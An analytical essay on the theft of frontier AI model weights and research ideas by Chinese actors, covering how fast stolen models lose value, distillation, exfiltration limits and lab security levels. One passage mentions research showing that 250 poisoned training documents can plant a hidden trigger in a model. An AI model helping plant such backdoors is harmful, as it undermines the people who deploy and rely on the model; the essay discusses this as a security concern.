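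The Gillis' theory suggests that research know-how should be the safest of these secrets, because so much of it is unwritten. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in conversation. Their example is the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, which they say could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Unwritten knowledge is therefore not always tacit. According to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology.

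Such ideas can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory that learned a year's improvements at once could train an equally capable model with about a third of the computing power. This would especially help Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

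Other know-how is tacit, such as an experienced engineer's sense of what is going wrong in a long training run. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warns that companies are turning more of this experience into files so that AI agents can use it. His example is an EUV lithography machine, which takes decades of experience to keep running. Until now, that experience has been in the heads of teams of engineers. If companies record it, hackers can take it, and the friction argument will weaken in one of the fields where it has held up best. The prediction is plausible, but Lohn doesn't cite a case in which this has happened.

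### The file is the product

Someone with complete F-22 drawings would still need the right alloys, machine tools and test pilots, and years of practice. A laboratory with a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". Because the copy is exact, the laboratory avoids the trial and error a foundry goes through when learning to make turbine blades without faults.

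Stolen weights contain the skill the model acquired in training, unlike a stolen recipe, which leaves out the baker's skill. A thief can therefore use the model without the years of practice that the developer's engineers may have needed to train it.

Toner puts a leading model's weights at several terabytes, which is large but manageable. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. Someone who receives a mass of stolen Pentagon files has to work out which ones are useful, but a model's weights need little sorting.

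Weights are almost a complete product, but Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that an AI system may also include tools and methods that get better answers out of the model. A thief who took only the weights might therefore get worse results than the owner. This should not delay a Chinese developer for long, since it already has such tools and methods for its own models.

No publicly known theft has tested these arguments. The thefts that Toner lists involved chip designs, internal messages and training data, but no frontier model's weights, so they offer no evidence of how quickly China could put a stolen model to use.

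### What would still slow a thief

China's supply of chips would limit how widely it could use a stolen model. That limit would matter less to an intelligence agency looking for flaws in software than to a company with millions of customers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, suggests that a thief could also use the stolen model to train smaller ones that are cheaper to run. This is distillation, but the thief would not need fake accounts. It should also work better, because someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, as well as the words it chooses.

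Training a successor would be harder. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen model gives the thief one product, whereas a stolen research idea can improve several generations of products. A thief could adapt the stolen model and build on it, but would need its own researchers and computing power to go much further. But Banerjee says the thief might also get research secrets, because a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal them when questioned, and a hacker who can reach the weights has probably taken other secrets too.

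The thief also has to trust the model. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger, and thinks Chinese officials worry about such tampering. They would have good reason to hesitate before putting an American model in a weapon. Banerjee suggests that a developer could plant a secret passphrase in its own model to identify stolen copies. That would discourage a thief from selling access to the public but would not stop an army from using the model in private.

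The Gillis' forecast is most convincing about weapons. Before a language model could help guide a missile, engineers would have to connect it to the missile's sensors and test it in conditions the model's makers never considered. A Chinese company would have to do similar work to use a stolen model in a factory.

But American forces and companies have to do much of this work too. The United States began work on the F-22 more than ten years before China began work on the J-20, so every difficulty China met prolonged the American lead. By contrast, both countries might begin fitting a new AI model into their weapons within months of each other. The difficulty would then delay both sides, and would protect the American lead only if American engineers overcame it faster.

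### What a six-month lead is worth

According to Lohn, Chinese models have tended to be about six months behind the American leaders. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind, both sides improve at the same steady pace, and the developer steals the leader's current public model. The theft immediately puts the developer six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Three months later, its own research would have closed half of that gap, so the theft is worth only three months. After six months, it could have built an equally good model itself, so the theft no longer gives it an advantage.

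The thief can avoid falling back by stealing again. If it took the leader's newest model every three months, it would never be more than three months behind. It could also learn from what it took, and if it learned enough to keep half of the original gain, it would stay three months behind instead of six.

The calculation changes if the target is a model that the leader has not released. Suppose this model is four months ahead of the leader's public one and ten months ahead of the thief's. Distillation can't close that gap, because outsiders can't query the model. Lohn made this point in April about Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not use, and said China would have to steal it even to find out what it could do. In the example, stealing the unreleased model would gain the thief ten months and put it four months ahead of anything an American customer can buy.

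Banerjee and The Cipher Brief say a stolen model would be especially valuable if it could speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times as fast. The last column of the table is based on a more modest assumption, that the model doubles the thief's pace.

| Months since the theft | Gain from a current public model | Gain from an unreleased model | Gain from an unreleased model that doubles the pace of research |
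|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each figure shows how many months ahead the thief is of where it would have been without the theft. In the last column, the gain shrinks for five months as the stolen model ages. By then the thief's own faster research has produced something just as good, and the gain then grows by a month every month. The usual argument that stolen technology soon becomes outdated no longer holds, because the model keeps helping the thief make newer technology.

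A thief with few chips probably wouldn't double its research pace, because AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model. If the thief's pace rose by only a quarter, the gain would fall to two months by the eighth month and then grow slowly. The leader would also be using its own model to speed up research, so the thief might not catch up even with a large gain.

### Better thieves and faster ageing

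The past decade suggests that China could now do more with stolen AI secrets than the sceptics' evidence implies. DeepSeek and Moonshot train and run large models themselves, so they already have most of what they would need to use a foreign competitor's work, unlike the factory that licensed the Rolls-Royce Spey. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conclude that the value of a stolen idea depends heavily on what the recipient can already do. Estimates based on the China of 2015 therefore probably understate what Chinese laboratories would gain today.

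The comparison with stolen aircraft designs fits code and research ideas better than it fits model weights. Running a finished model takes much less skill than training one, so even a fairly weak laboratory could use stolen weights. It would need greater skill mainly to adapt the model and build on it.

One reply is that capable laboratories also need theft less. Fedasiuk points to the serious research that Chinese developers do themselves. The six-month example supports this, because a smaller gap makes the gain from theft both smaller and shorter. A thief six months behind gains an average of three months for half a year, while one three months behind gains an average of a month and a half for three months, a quarter as much in total. So as China gets closer to the frontier, an ordinary stolen model becomes easier for its laboratories to use but less useful to them.

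China's aims may also make stealing models less tempting. Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most users. A stolen model that is expensive to run would not help much with that. But Lohn thinks China's reasons to steal are growing, because the best models now give an advantage in hacking.

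Another reply is that stolen technology becomes obsolete sooner in fields where research moves quickly. Kao and Tadepalli found the victims' losses concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, and AI is among those that spend the most. But their finding concerns sales, and a stolen model might do lasting harm in other ways. If Chinese hackers used one for six months to break into foreign networks, they could keep their access after the model was obsolete. Lohn adds that American AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would be valuable to any intruder who gained access to it.

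### What is worth protecting?

RAND has studied the security of AI secrets in the most detail, but it has not estimated what they are worth. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* said that weights encode a model's core capabilities, and warned that companies would need to start investing in security at once if AI improved rapidly. The 2026 study argues that some research ideas are more valuable in some respects than any single model. It draws on 20 experts and a review of published work, and does not measure the effect of a particular theft. RAND therefore offers informed support for the view that stolen weights are useful immediately, but no estimate of their value to compare with the cost of protecting them.

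If Ord's scenario is right, companies can spend somewhat less on protecting weights, and access to chips matters more. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts that some models are hardly worth guarding ("who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen"), but insists that laboratories must be able to protect the far more powerful models that will follow.

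As a compromise, Brundage proposes protecting the most capable weights and accepting that many research secrets will leak. Weights are easier to protect because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, whereas a researcher can leave with an idea in their head. Hardly anyone at an AI company needs direct access to the weights, so the company can keep them in a data centre that strictly limits what leaves it.

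The six-month example suggests that such limits could work even if they only slowed a thief down. If a thief could copy only ten gigabytes a day without being noticed, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. By then a rival six months behind could have built something as good. The thief could shorten the wait by storing the model's numbers less precisely, and smaller models would be quicker to copy.

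Distillation limits this protection because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out, it bypasses the security that companies have paid for to guard their weights. Security spending should therefore do the most good for unreleased models, since securing a data centre can protect nearly all of their value but only part of a public model's. The Cipher Brief article recommends that the US government help protect unreleased models by sharing intelligence about hackers and providing security services.

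Strict security slows research. RAND's highest levels of protection for research ideas include isolated buildings, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brundage thinks companies could not accept measures that halve their research speed, because their closest competitors are only a few months behind. Even a 10 per cent slowdown would set the leader back 1.2 months over a year. That delay may not be worth accepting to protect a model that a rival will match in six months anyway, but it is worth accepting if it prevents the theft of a model that would speed up the rival's research.

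Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic below the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to guard against insiders and organised criminals. A company below that level is unlikely to stop a determined state.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that American laboratories should not push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. Harjas cites as evidence break-ins by security start-ups, including one in July that took over two employee accounts at OpenAI. Taking over an account falls far short of copying the weights, but it shows that outsiders can get in. Harjas wants to preserve the American lead so that developers can slow down and make AI safe. But waiting would use up some of that lead, since a rival six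 months behind could catch up without stealing anything if the leader stopped for six months.
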